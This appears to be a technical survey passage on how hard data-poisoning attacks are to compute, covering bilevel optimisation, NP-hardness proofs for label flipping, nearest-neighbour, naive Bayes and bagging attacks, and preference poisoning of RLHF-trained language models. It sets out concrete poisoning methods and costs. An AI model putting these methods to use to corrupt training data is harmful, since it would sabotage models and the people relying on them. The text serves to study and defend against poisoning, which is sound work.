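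When $f$ is finite everywhere, the construction uses a smooth function $Q(x,t)$, which exists by a theorem of Whitney, that is zero where $t \ge f(x)$ and positive elsewhere. The follower minimises $Q$ over $t$, so it may return any $t \ge f(x)$. The leader minimises $t$ and, under the optimistic convention, gets $t = f(x)$. Building the program from smooth functions therefore guarantees very little, because $f$ could still jump at every whole number or have infinitely many local minima between 0 and 1.

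Much of this difficulty remains even when the inner problem is convex. Suppose the follower chooses $w$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $-xw$, which is linear in $w$ and therefore convex. The best choice jumps from $w=0$ when $x$ is negative to $w=1$ when $x$ is positive. Bolte and colleagues used switches like this one to build every lower semicontinuous piecewise polynomial function. When they allowed some inner variables to be unbounded, they could drop the semicontinuity requirement.

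Bolte and colleagues also allowed the follower's feasible set to be any closed, bounded, convex set that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe. Convex inner problems then produce exactly the same objectives as nonconvex polynomial ones over a bounded box. But they don't know an efficient way to write down the convex sets this requires, so the result doesn't show that convex inner problems are as hard to compute with as nonconvex ones.

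Strong convexity removes the jumps. A strongly convex loss curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola in every direction, so it has a single minimum. If the loss is also smooth and the parameters have no constraints, that minimum moves smoothly with the data. A ridge penalty makes least-squares regression strongly convex, but the attacker's problem is still nonconvex because it contains products of data and parameters.

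### What depends on P versus NP

The hardness proofs hold whether or not P equals NP. The further claim that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every bilevel linear program holds only if P differs from NP. Whether it does was still an open question in early December 2026.

If P equals NP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses into P, so bilevel linear and integer programs would have polynomial-time algorithms. The bilevel polynomial programs studied by Bolte and colleagues might not, because Bolte and colleagues proved that these programs are at least as hard as the second level of the hierarchy, but not that they belong to it.

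If P differs from NP, none of these general classes has a polynomial-time algorithm that solves every case. To conclude that integer bilevel programs are strictly harder than linear ones, we would need NP to differ from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Most researchers believe it does, but nobody has derived this from P differing from NP. The theorem about semicontinuous functions and the counterexample to grid search depend on neither assumption.

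### From the general class to poisoning

Research on poisoning sometimes cites general hardness results as a reason to use approximate methods. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (Mehra and Hamm, 2019) tests its method on poisoning, among other tasks. It notes that bilevel programs are NP-hard even with a linear outer objective and a quadratic inner one, citing *Some properties of the bilevel programming problem* (Bard, 1991). That result is a fair reason not to expect a fast method for every bilevel program, but it doesn't show that poisoning is hard, because a hard class can contain easy problems.

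One easy problem fits that description. Ridge regression has a quadratic training loss. Suppose an attacker may shift each training response by up to 0.1 and wants to raise the model's prediction for one chosen input. The fitted weights are linear in the responses, so the prediction is a sum $\sum_i c_i y_i$, where the coefficients $c_i$ depend only on the features and the penalty. The attacker computes the coefficients, then shifts each response by 0.1, up if its coefficient is positive and down if it is negative. No permitted attack raises the prediction more, and finding this one takes little more work than training the model.

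The knapsack proof doesn't apply to this attack because the follower's reply is a straight line. The proof needs a reply that changes slope, as $\min(x, 1-x)$ does at $x=0.5$. To prove that a particular kind of poisoning is NP-hard, someone has to encode knapsack or another NP-hard problem in a training set, a budget and a target amount of damage, using only the changes the attacker may make and the training method the victim uses.

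## Is poisoning itself proved hard, or only bilevel programs in general?

Researchers have found such encodings for several kinds of poisoning, so some poisoning problems are NP-hard in their own right. But each proof applies to one kind of victim, one set of permitted changes and one goal, and changing any of these can make the problem easy.

### Label flips against linear classifiers

Gupta and colleagues proved that deciding whether fewer than $\kappa$ label flips are enough for an attack to succeed is NP-complete. Their attacker only needs some linear classifier to fit all the flipped labels and give one test point the desired label.

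The problem is in NP because, given a list of flips, we can check in polynomial time whether a suitable classifier exists. Each label puts one linear inequality on the weights, and linear programming determines whether any weights satisfy all the inequalities.

The hardness proof encodes the vertex cover problem. A vertex cover of a network is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. A triangle's cover needs two vertices, because any single vertex misses the edge opposite it. Deciding whether a network has a cover with fewer than $\kappa$ vertices is NP-complete.

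Gupta and colleagues encode the triangle with four features, one for each vertex and one extra. Each vertex becomes a training point labelled −1, and each edge becomes one labelled +1. The test point has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it labelled −1. The last column below gives the scores from the weights $(3, 3, -1, -1)$, with no bias term.

| Point | Features | Clean label | Label after two flips | Score |
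|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | +1 | 3 |
| Vertex 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | +1 | 3 |
| Vertex 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Edge 1–2 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | +1 | +1 | 5 |
| Edge 2–3 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Edge 1–3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Test point | (0, 0, 0, 1) | | −1 (desired) | −1 |

The table shows that a vertex cover gives an attack. The attacker flips the labels of vertices 1 and 2, which form a cover, and the weights then fit all six labels and give the test point −1. The same method works for any network, with weight 3 for vertices in the cover and −1 for everything else.

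For the other direction, suppose an attack succeeds. The test point's score is $w_4$, so $w_4$ must be negative. An edge point that keeps its label must satisfy $w_i + w_j + w_4 \ge 0$, so $w_i$ or $w_j$ must be positive. But a vertex point that keeps its label −1 has a negative weight. The attacker must therefore have flipped at least one end of every edge whose label is unchanged. If the attacker flipped an edge point, we can flip one of its ends instead, without using more flips. The flipped vertices then form a vertex cover no larger than the original number of flips, so one flip can't be enough for the triangle.

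The printed proof also allows the classifier a bias $b$, which leaves a gap. The weights $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ with bias −3 fit all six clean labels and already give the test point −1, so the attacker needs no flips. Adding $\kappa$ training points at the origin, all labelled +1, repairs the proof. The score at the origin is $b$. An attacker with fewer than $\kappa$ flips cannot flip all of them, and no classifier fits identical points with different labels, so $b$ cannot be negative. The argument about edges then works as before.

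### The halfspace with the fewest errors

Gupta and colleagues' problem is closely related to finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors, which computer scientists have known to be NP-hard since the 1970s. If a classifier gives the test point the desired label, the attacker can complete the attack by flipping the label of every training point that classifier gets wrong. The smallest number of flips is therefore the smallest number of training errors made by any such classifier.

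This connection gives a second proof of hardness. For any training set, we can add a feature that is 0 for every training point and 1 for the test point. The new weight affects only the test point, so the attacker can get the desired label there without any extra flips. The number of flips needed is then exactly the number of training errors the best halfspace makes. This proof works with or without a bias, but it is less informative about attacks, because every flip changes a label that the best linear classifier already gets wrong. In the vertex cover construction, a linear classifier fits the clean labels perfectly, so flips are needed only to achieve the attacker's goal.

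### A suitable classifier may not be the one training returns

The theorem is about the whole set of linear classifiers and doesn't involve the victim's loss. A particular training method may pick a different member of that set.

This happens even in the triangle example. After the two flips, least squares without a bias returns the weights $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. They fit all six labels but give the test point a score of $\tfrac13$, so the prediction is +1 and the attack fails. A linear SVM without a bias and with a very large $C$ returns $(1, 1, -1, 1)$ and also predicts +1.

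An attacker facing a particular victim may therefore need more flips than Gupta and colleagues' minimum. The attacker may also need fewer, because a real training method doesn't have to fit every label. Their definition counts each label that the classifier gets wrong as a flip, even if the clean data contained many examples that no linear classifier could fit.

### Bounds on the number of flips

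Gupta and colleagues use a mixed-integer program, with a 0-or-1 variable for each training label, to find the exact minimum for small datasets. For larger datasets, they compute a lower and an upper bound.

The lower bound comes from splitting the training set into parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. This works because any successful attack on the whole set also succeeds on each part, so it must use at least the minimum number of flips in that part. The bound can be very loose. If we split the triangle example into vertex points and edge points, neither part needs any flips, so the lower bound is 0, while the true minimum is 2.

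For the upper bound, they add copies of the test point with the desired label to the training set, one more copy than there are training examples, and train a classifier on the enlarged set. If the classifier gives the test point the desired label, they count its errors on the original training set. Flipping the labels of the misclassified examples is a valid attack. An exact search for the halfspace with the fewest errors on the enlarged set would give the true minimum number of flips, but training minimises a loss such as the hinge loss.

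They tested both bounds on 15 datasets. These are some of the averages per test point, together with how often a classifier trained on the flipped labels gave the test point the desired label:

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Desired label after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
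| Emotion in text (BERT features) | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |
| Tweets (word features) | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 | 100% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The upper bounds are useful to an attacker, and each took less than two minutes to compute on average. But the gaps between the upper and lower bounds are too wide to tell us how close these attacks are to optimal. On 11 of the 15 datasets, the average lower bound was below one flip. The census average also combines very different values, since the lower bound was 0 for most test points but above 500 for 5% of them.

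Gupta and colleagues compared their upper bound with the method from *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, which uses knowledge of the victim's model and loss. That paper reports that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points could always flip a prediction. In the comparison, however, the method found an attack for every test point on only two of the 15 datasets, and for only 8% of the test points in the digit data. On film reviews with word features, it always succeeded, using 67 flips on average against an upper bound of 1,758. So an attacker who knows the victim's model and loss can sometimes succeed with far fewer flips than one who needs a classifier that fits every label.

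### A victim with a specified training method

Poisoning can be hard even when the training method is fixed. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on human judgments of which of two answers is better. In the paper's simplified version, the model's scores are linear in fixed features and training has exactly one solution. The attacker flips judgments to make training return a chosen model.

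Each flip adds a fixed vector to the gradient of the training loss, regardless of the current parameters, so the attacker must find a set of judgments to flip whose vectors add up to a target. Yang and colleagues state that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general, and an example with one feature is enough to prove it.

Suppose every judgment prefers the first answer, and the first answer's feature exceeds the second's by $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in the $n$ comparisons. The attacker wants training to leave the model at its starting parameters. At those parameters, each judgment contributes a term proportional to $a_i$ to the gradient, and flipping the judgment reverses the term's sign. The gradient is zero only if the flipped differences add up to half the total. If the differences are 4, 6 and 10, the attacker can flip the judgment whose difference is 10. Deciding whether a list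 of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is a standard NP-complete problem.

With the starting parameters as the origin, this training problem is logistic regression with a ridge penalty, so the proof covers that classifier too. However, the attacker in this proof must reach an exact set of parameters, which is a stricter goal than causing damage. The proof also requires numbers with many digits, because a computer can quickly list every sum the flips can reach if the numbers are small.

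### Adding one point to a nearest-neighbour classifier

An attacker who adds training examples can face an NP-hard problem even when limited to adding one. *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld, 2022) studies a classifier that gives each new point the most common label among its $k$ closest training points. The attacker chooses the added point's features so that as many target points as possible get the added point's label.

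When $k=1$, each target that doesn't yet have the desired label is the centre of a ball that reaches to its nearest training point. If the added point falls inside the ball, it becomes the target's nearest neighbour and changes the prediction. The attacker therefore must find a point that lies in as many balls as possible.

In two dimensions this problem is easy. The balls are discs, and the attacker only has to check their centres and the points where two of their boundaries cross (at most 9,900 crossings for 100 targets). The hardness proof uses one dimension per vertex of a network. It gives each vertex a ball and each edge a heavily weighted ball. The vertex balls at the two ends of an edge overlap, but no point lies in both of them and in the edge's ball. The vertices whose balls contain the best point therefore form the largest set with no edge between any two members, and finding that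 set is NP-hard.

### Naive Bayes with one or several test points

Whether poisoning is hard sometimes depends on how many predictions are under attack. Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, study a classifier that works by counting. For each label, it multiplies the share of training examples with that label by the share of those examples that match the test point on each feature in turn. It then predicts the label with the largest product.

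The attacker changes individual feature values in the training set, but not the labels. For a single test point, an algorithm can find the fewest changes needed in time $O(nmd)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $m$ the number of labels and $d$ the number of features.

The method is greedy. To lower the current winner's product, the attacker removes matches from the feature with the fewest matches, because removing one there reduces the product most. To raise a rival's product, the attacker adds matches to the feature with the fewest. Bian and colleagues proved that the attacker never needs to mix the two, so it is enough to try each separately and keep the one that needs fewer changes.

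One of their examples has nine training points with two features each. The winning label has four points, with two matches on one feature and three on the other, so its product is $\tfrac49\cdot\tfrac24\cdot\tfrac34 = 0.167$. The rival has five points, with one and two matches, so its product is 0.044. Removing one match from the winner reduces its product to 0.083, which is still above the rival's, and removing a second reduces it to zero. Raising the rival's product above the winner's would instead take three changes, so the minimum is two.

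With several test points, finding the fewest changes that alter all the predictions is NP-complete whenever the number of features is fixed at three or more. One changed value affects every test point that shares it, so the attacker can no longer treat the predictions separately.

The proof again uses vertex cover. Each edge of the network becomes a test point, and each vertex becomes a feature value that appears in exactly one training example with the winning label. Changing that value in the training example makes the winning label's product zero for every edge that touches the vertex. The attacker thus needs a set of vertices that touches every edge. (The construction makes raising the rival label too expensive to help.)

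For example, a network with three vertices on the left, three on the right, and an edge between every left–right pair gives nine test points, one per edge. Three changes, one for each left vertex, are enough to alter all nine predictions. Bian and colleagues' practical method solves each test point separately and combines the changes, so it may choose left vertices for some edges and right vertices for others, and end up with six changes.

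### Bagged ensembles and the direction of a proof

Bagging trains many classifiers on different subsets of the training data and combines their predictions by voting. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines how many predictions an attacker can change at once by modifying a limited number of training examples. It assumes the attacker controls the vote of any classifier whose subset contains a modified example.

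They call this problem NP-hard because it can be written as an integer program with 0-or-1 variables, and solving such programs is NP-complete in general. This doesn't prove that the problem is hard. It shows that a fast method for integer programs would solve the attack, but a hardness proof has to show that a fast method for the attack would solve some known hard problem. Even an easy problem, such as finding the largest of ten numbers, can be written as an integer program, with one variable per number and a constraint that exactly one variable equals 1.

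Mohgaonkar and colleagues provide a counterexample from poisoning itself. In their ensembles, each training label belongs to only one subset. They write the label-flipping attack on one prediction as an integer program and then solve it in polynomial time, given the fewest flips needed to change each classifier's vote to each class. With two classes, the attacker simply buys the cheapest votes first. With more classes, the problem becomes a knapsack problem with small whole numbers, which is easy. (Finding the cost of each vote can still be hard, depending on the classifier.)

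When subsets overlap, though, the attack is NP-hard under Chen and colleagues' assumptions. They note that finding the fewest examples that influence more than half the classifiers is an NP-hard covering problem, which points towards a proof. The missing construction comes from vertex cover. Each vertex of a network becomes a training example, and each of the network's $E$ edges becomes a classifier trained on the examples at its two ends. Another $E-1$ classifiers are each trained on two examples that appear nowhere else. There are two classes, and all $2E-1$ classifiers agree on the prediction.

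The attacker needs $E$ votes to overturn it. Modifying a vertex cover is enough, because it gives control of all $E$ edge classifiers. Each extra classifier takes one modification to capture. The attacker can always use that modification on an endpoint of an uncovered edge instead, so the extra classifiers never reduce the number of modifications needed. The minimum number of modifications is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover. For the triangle, two modifications are enough to capture three of the five votes.

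Chen and colleagues' claim is therefore right, although their argument doesn't prove it. The construction needs only one test point, so the hardness comes from the overlap between subsets. But it uses worst-case subsets, whereas bagging normally draws them at random.

### Which attacks the proofs cover

| Victim | Permitted change | Goal | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any linear classifier that fits all the labels | Flip labels | Change one prediction | NP-complete |
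| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | Flip labels | Produce chosen parameters | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbour | Add one example | Control as many predictions as possible | NP-hard as the number of features grows |
| Naive Bayes | Change feature values | Change one prediction | Polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes, at least three features | Change feature values | Change several predictions | NP-complete |
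| Bagging with overlapping subsets | Modify examples | Change one prediction | NP-hard |
| Voting with disjoint subsets | Flip labels | Change one prediction | Polynomial time if the cost of each vote is known |

These results don't cover the attacks on SVMs and ridge regression in which the attacker adds examples with chosen features to raise the overall loss, or attacks on a neural network with a fixed training run. For these attacks, the local maxima and the solver runs that never finished are evidence of difficulty, but they don't prove NP-hardness.

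Other combinations of attack and model vary in difficulty. Finding the best examples to remove from a regression dataset becomes hard as the number of features grows, while label flipping against some strongly regularised models takes only polynomial time.

A validation set can contain just one point, so a hardness result for one prediction also applies to the number of errors on a validation set, provided that the victim and permitted changes stay the same. The reverse isn't true in general, and Naive Bayes is a counterexample.

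### Why hard cases say little about typical datasets

All of these proofs use specially constructed datasets. In the triangle example, the training points encode the edges of a network, which real loan applications or digit images are unlikely to do. If P differs from NP, every polynomial-time method must fail on some datasets, but those datasets may not resemble the ones attackers face.

When the minimum number of label flips is small, it can also be easy to find. For example, a classifier could label one handwritten 0 as a 4 after two flips. To check whether one flip would be enough, we only have to try flipping each of the 1,404 training labels and solve a linear program each time. For ten flips, however, there are about $8 \times 10^{24}$ combinations.

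The number of features matters in a similar way. If it is fixed at $d$, the number of ways a linear classifier can label $n$ points grows roughly as $n^d$, so trying them all takes polynomial time. For the loan data, with 18 features and 11,200 examples, $n^d$ is about $10^{73}$, so this polynomial-time algorithm is useless in practice. Conversely, an algorithm that takes exponential time in the worst case can be fast on real data.

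Vartanian and colleagues use this second possibility. Their exact algorithm for placing one point can take exponential time, but it finds progressively better attacks as it runs, so the attacker can stop it early. They found that nearest-neighbour classifiers were vulnerable in practice despite the hardness result. Reducing the number of dimensions in a set of digit images made the attacks up to 26% less effective on average and raised the prediction error by less than one percentage point.

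The same caution appears in work on evasion, where the attacker changes an input to the trained model instead of the training data. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves that finding an input that gets a chosen prediction from an ensemble of decision trees is NP-complete, but notes that the ensembles produced by common training methods may still be easy to evade.

A defender also can't rely on the attacker's problem being NP-hard, because an attack can do plenty of damage without being optimal. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves that, under its assumptions about the data, polynomial-time poisoning attacks can greatly increase the probability of a bad outcome that already has a small constant probability, such as 1 in 1,000.

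## What if training has several solutions, or jumps between them?

We can check a proposed attack by retraining the model and measuring the damage, but only if retraining has a single possible result. When several parameter settings fit the poisoned data equally well, the damage may differ greatly between them, and the bilevel program doesn't specify which one the victim gets. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) calls such a program ill-posed without a rule for choosing one.

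### A tie between labels

Suppose a model predicts the same number $w$ for every input. The training set has $a$ labels equal to +1 and $b$ labels equal to −1, and training minimises the total absolute error

$$a\,|w-1| + b\,|w+1|.$$

This loss has slope $b-a$ between −1 and 1, and it rises as $w$ moves away from that interval on either side. Training therefore returns the majority label. With $a=4$ and $b=2$, it returns $w=1$.

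An attacker flips one label, so that $a=b=3$. Every $w$ from −1 to 1 is now a solution, with a loss of 6. If the damage is $|w-1|$, the error on a validation example labelled +1, it can be anything from 0 to 2, depending on which solution training returns.

The optimistic convention gives the attacker the most damaging solution and the pessimistic convention gives the least damaging one. Writing $S(D')$ for the set of solutions, the two versions of the attacker's objective are

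$$F_{\text{opt}}(D') = \max_{w \in S(D')} J(w), \qquad F_{\text{pess}}(D') = \min_{w \in S(D')} J(w).$$

The flip causes damage of 2 under the optimistic convention and 0 under the pessimistic one. A second flip breaks the tie, because training then returns $w=-1$ and the damage is 2 under either convention. The smallest budget that achieves damage of 2 is therefore one flip under the optimistic convention and two under the pessimistic one.

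In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) suggest that optimism may be reasonable for attacks on training data, since the learner has no antagonistic intent. But that doesn't mean training will reach the solution that is best for the attacker. The optimistic value is more useful to a defender, because it is an upper limit on the damage. The pessimistic value is the damage the attacker can count on.

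Gupta and colleagues' minimum number of label flips is optimistic in this sense, which is why two flips weren't enough against least squares in the triangle example.

### Why pessimism adds a third level

Under the optimistic convention, the attacker can treat $w$ as one more variable to choose, provided that it solves the training problem. If that problem is convex and sufficiently regular, its KKT conditions can replace it, which leaves an ordinary one-level program. The pessimistic version is

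$$\max_{D'} \; \min_{w} \; J(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_v L(v; D').$$

The KKT conditions would ensure that $w$ is a solution, but not that it is the least damaging one. Finding the least damaging solution requires another optimisation between the attacker's choice and the victim's training, so *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) describes the pessimistic problem as effectively a three-level task.

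The extra level doesn't always put the problem in a harder complexity class. For example, Buchheim proved that bilevel linear programs are in NP under both conventions. Measuring the damage of a given attack can even be easier under pessimism. If the training problem is convex, its solutions form a convex set, and most validation losses are convex in $w$. The pessimistic damage is then the minimum of a convex function over a convex set, which is usually easy to find. The optimistic damage is the maximum, which can be harder to find because there may be many local maxima.

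Finding the best poisoned data is still difficult. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pessimistic objective with a smooth approximation and follows its gradient. The method's assumptions fit an attack in which training is a smooth, convex problem and the validation loss is smooth, convex and grows without limit as the parameters do. The guarantee covers only a form of stationary point, so the method may miss the global optimum. The paper tests it on spam classification and other tasks, but not on poisoning.

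### Jumps and missing optima

Now let the attacker move any amount of weight $\delta$ from the +1 labels to the −1 labels, so that $a = 4-\delta$ and $b = 2+\delta$. Flipping one label corresponds to $\delta = 1$, flipping two corresponds to $\delta = 2$, and so on.

| Weight moved | Training may return | Optimistic damage | Pessimistic damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 1 | Anything from −1 to 1 | 2 | 0 |
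| More than 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

This solution map is outer semicontinuous. This means that if a sequence of training sets approaches a limit and their solutions approach some $w$, then $w$ is a solution for the limiting training set. Here the solution is 1 just before the tie and −1 just after it, and both are solutions at the tie. Bolte and colleagues use a theorem of Berge to show that the map has this property whenever the inner loss is continuous and its variables lie in a fixed, closed and bounded set.

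If the damage is also continuous in $w$, the optimistic objective is upper semicontinuous, meaning that its negative is lower semicontinuous. Such a function reaches its maximum over any closed and bounded set of choices, so an optimal attack exists.

Under the pessimistic convention, Pujara and Sinha's existence theorem also requires the solution map to satisfy a condition that other authors call inner semicontinuity. This means that any solution for one training set must have solutions close to it for all nearby training sets. The tie at $\delta=1$ violates this condition, because $w=0$ is a solution there but no other value of $\delta$ gives a solution near 0.

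As a result, an optimal attack may not exist. Suppose the attacker wants to move as little weight as possible while guaranteeing damage of 2. Any $\delta$ above 1 is enough, but 1 itself isn't, so there is no smallest sufficient amount. The attacker can try 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on, moving less weight each time, but these values converge to 1, which doesn't guarantee any damage. Salas gives an example with an optimistic optimum but no pessimistic one, and *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) gives another in which a local optimum exists but a global one doesn't.

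The usual remedy is to assume that the pessimistic objective is upper semicontinuous if it is maximised, or lower semicontinuous if it is minimised. *Applicability of the MPCC approach to Zeng reformulations* (2026) notes that, over a closed and bounded set of choices, this guarantees that an optimum exists and that any limit of choices whose values approach the optimum is also optimal. If the attacker can only flip whole labels, this assumption is unnecessary because there are finitely many possible training sets, so at least one must be optimal.

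Jumps are also a problem for gradient methods. The damage in the table is flat on both sides of the tie, so its gradient is zero and doesn't indicate that a slightly larger change would do damage of 2. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) cites a more general result that if the inner problem is convex but not strongly convex, the outer objective can be discontinuous and may have no stationary points.

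Training can also have no solution. If a linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty can always reduce its loss by scaling up the weights. Flipping one label may make the classes inseparable and give the problem a finite solution.

### What a ridge penalty changes

Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ to the loss in the label example makes it strongly convex. Between −1 and 1 its derivative is $b-a+\lambda w$, so the solution is

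$$w = \frac{a-b}{\lambda}, \quad \text{clipped to } [-1, 1].$$

Training now has one solution for every dataset, and the two conventions agree. The table shows the damage for several penalties.

| $\lambda$ | No flips | One flip | Two flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |

Even a tiny penalty on the size of $w$ selects $w=0$, the smallest of the tied solutions. The damage is then 1, halfway between the optimistic and pessimistic values.

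A unique solution can still be unstable. Until clipping takes effect, each unit of change in $a-b$ moves $w$ by $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, one hundredth of an example's weight is enough to change $a-b$ from 0.01 to −0.01, which moves $w$ from 1 to −1 and raises the damage from 0 to 2. The objective is continuous, but it will appear to jump in a search that takes larger steps. A penalty of 10 prevents this, but the model then has an error of 0.8 before anyone attacks it.

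The same trade-off appears in models with many parameters. Suppose the training loss is smooth and strongly convex, curving upwards by at least $\lambda$ in every direction. If $w$ is the solution for $D$ and $w'$ the solution for $D'$, then

$$\|w' - w\| \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\|\nabla L(w; D')\|.$$

The gradient at $w$ was zero before the attack, so the right-hand side measures the gradient that the poison adds there. For the same added gradient, halving $\lambda$ doubles the distance the solution could move.

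Much research on bilevel programs assumes a strongly convex inner problem because strong convexity makes the inner solution unique and stable. For a smooth loss, it also guarantees that the attacker can solve the linear equations for how the parameters respond to the poison. At the tie, without a penalty, the second derivative is zero and those equations don't determine a rate. Smoothness alone can't replace strong convexity, as Bolte and colleagues' theorem showed. According to *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition* (2025), it is usually unrealistic to assume a unique inner solution, but there is no complete general theory beyond strong convexity.

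An attacker could add a ridge penalty to make the calculation easier, but if the real victim trains without one, the attack would be optimal against a different victim. The calculation would also assume that training favours small parameters when several solutions fit equally well.

### Neural networks with many solutions

A neural network with more parameters than training examples can often fit the data in infinitely many ways. Some of these solutions differ only in their parameters. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the predictions unchanged. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes an approach that optimises over functions instead of parameters, which removes this kind of duplication. But two networks can agree on every training example and still make different predictions on the validation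 set, and that difference matters to the attacker.

Recent work deals with solutions that form a smooth, connected surface. Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization*, proved that the outer objective cannot jump if the inner loss satisfies a suitable growth condition near its minima. It can still have kinks. Suppose the training loss is

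$$\bigl((w_1-\theta)^2 + w_2^2 - 1\bigr)^2,$$

where the attacker controls $\theta$. The solutions form a circle of radius 1 centred at $(\theta, 0)$, which slides smoothly as $\theta$ changes. If the damage is $w_1^2$, the optimistic attacker gets $(1+|\theta|)^2$, which has a kink at $\theta=0$. There the most damaging solution switches from the left side of the circle to the right.

*Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) showed that such switches are the main obstacle. Under the paper's conditions, the objective is differentiable even when training has infinitely many solutions, as long as there is only one optimistic solution for each nearby outer choice. The paper's gradient formula uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores the directions along the surface of solutions. But the conditions are demanding, because they require every local minimum of the training loss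 to be global.

Their method draws $N$ approximate solutions at random, keeps the one that is best for the outer problem, and differentiates there. The part of their error bound that depends on $N$ shrinks as $N^{-1/k}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the surface of solutions. Halving that part takes $2^k$ times as many samples, which is about 1,000 times as many for $k=10$ and $10^{30}$ for $k=100$. For large language models, they used a variant that needs less computation, and they used it to reweight sources of training data, not to poison them.

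### Treating the training run as the inner problem

Real training returns one model, and the details of the run can determine which one. Suppose the victim in the label example has three labels of each kind, starts at $w=0$ and processes one example at a time, moving $w$ by 0.5 towards that example's label unless it is already there. If the +1 labels come first, $w$ rises to 1 and then falls to −0.5, and the damage is 1.5. If the −1 labels come first, $w$ ends at 0.5, and the damage is 0.5. If the labels alternate, $w$ ends at 0. All three results are global minima of the same training loss, and stopping partway through would give others.

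The order of the examples can therefore harm training by itself. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tested this on handwritten digits by choosing which examples the networks saw first, without changing any images or labels. The networks kept learning but were still less accurate than a normally trained one at epoch 4 (an epoch is one pass through the data).

Sosnin and colleagues' exact formulation already includes these details in the training function $M$. We can show the role of chance by writing the trained parameters as $w = M(D', r)$, where the seed $r$ determines all the random choices and $M$ includes the learning rate and stopping time. The attacker's objective is then $J(M(D', r))$, which has one value for each dataset and seed, so it needs no optimistic or pessimistic convention.

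Muñoz-González and Lupu (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, computed poison points by differentiating back through the training procedure. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, can differentiate exactly through thousands of training steps by storing some intermediate states and recomputing the rest. But with standard training, the exact gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful, because a small change to the data could change them greatly.

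They responded by making training smoother, for example by changing how the network pools and normalises its internal values. Altering 1,000 of 40,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, then reduced accuracy from 92% to 78%. The same poisoned images reduced accuracy under a standard training procedure from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop over a quarter smaller.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran into the same instability when they estimated how removing blocks of text would affect small language models learning arithmetic. In one model, the gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as they traced it back through training. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than $10^{52}$, and 44.7% of the estimates overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size made the estimates finite, but they then predicted the results of retraining little better than chance.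 Over windows of only 100 steps in a larger model, predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.86–0.99.

### What fixing the seed leaves out

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the error in predicting a retrained model's behaviour into two parts. One comes from misjudging the average effect of the data, and the other from randomness in training, which no function of the data can predict. Fixing the seed removes the random part. When random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 were removed under a fixed seed, its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. But these predictions describe how one particular model would have changed, and a victim who retrains with a new seed gets a different model.

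An attacker who doesn't know the seed has to maximise the average damage over the possible seeds. Suppose there are two equally likely seeds. Attack A does 10 damage with one seed and 0 with the other, attack B does the reverse, and attack C does 6 with either. An attacker who knows the seed can always do 10. One who doesn't should choose C, which averages 6, while A and B each average 5.

Estimating the average takes one training run per seed, which multiplies the compute needed to evaluate each attack. Engstrom and colleagues instead used new initial weights and reshuffled the data at each step of their attack, which makes the poison less likely to work for only one seed.

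Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of text by their estimated effect under different seeds, batch sizes and optimisers, and found correlations of at most 0.09 between the rankings. The blocks an attacker chose as most influential in one run would therefore be almost unrelated to the most influential blocks in another. Broader patterns did carry over between runs, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently overrepresented among the most influential blocks.

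### How much attacks vary between runs

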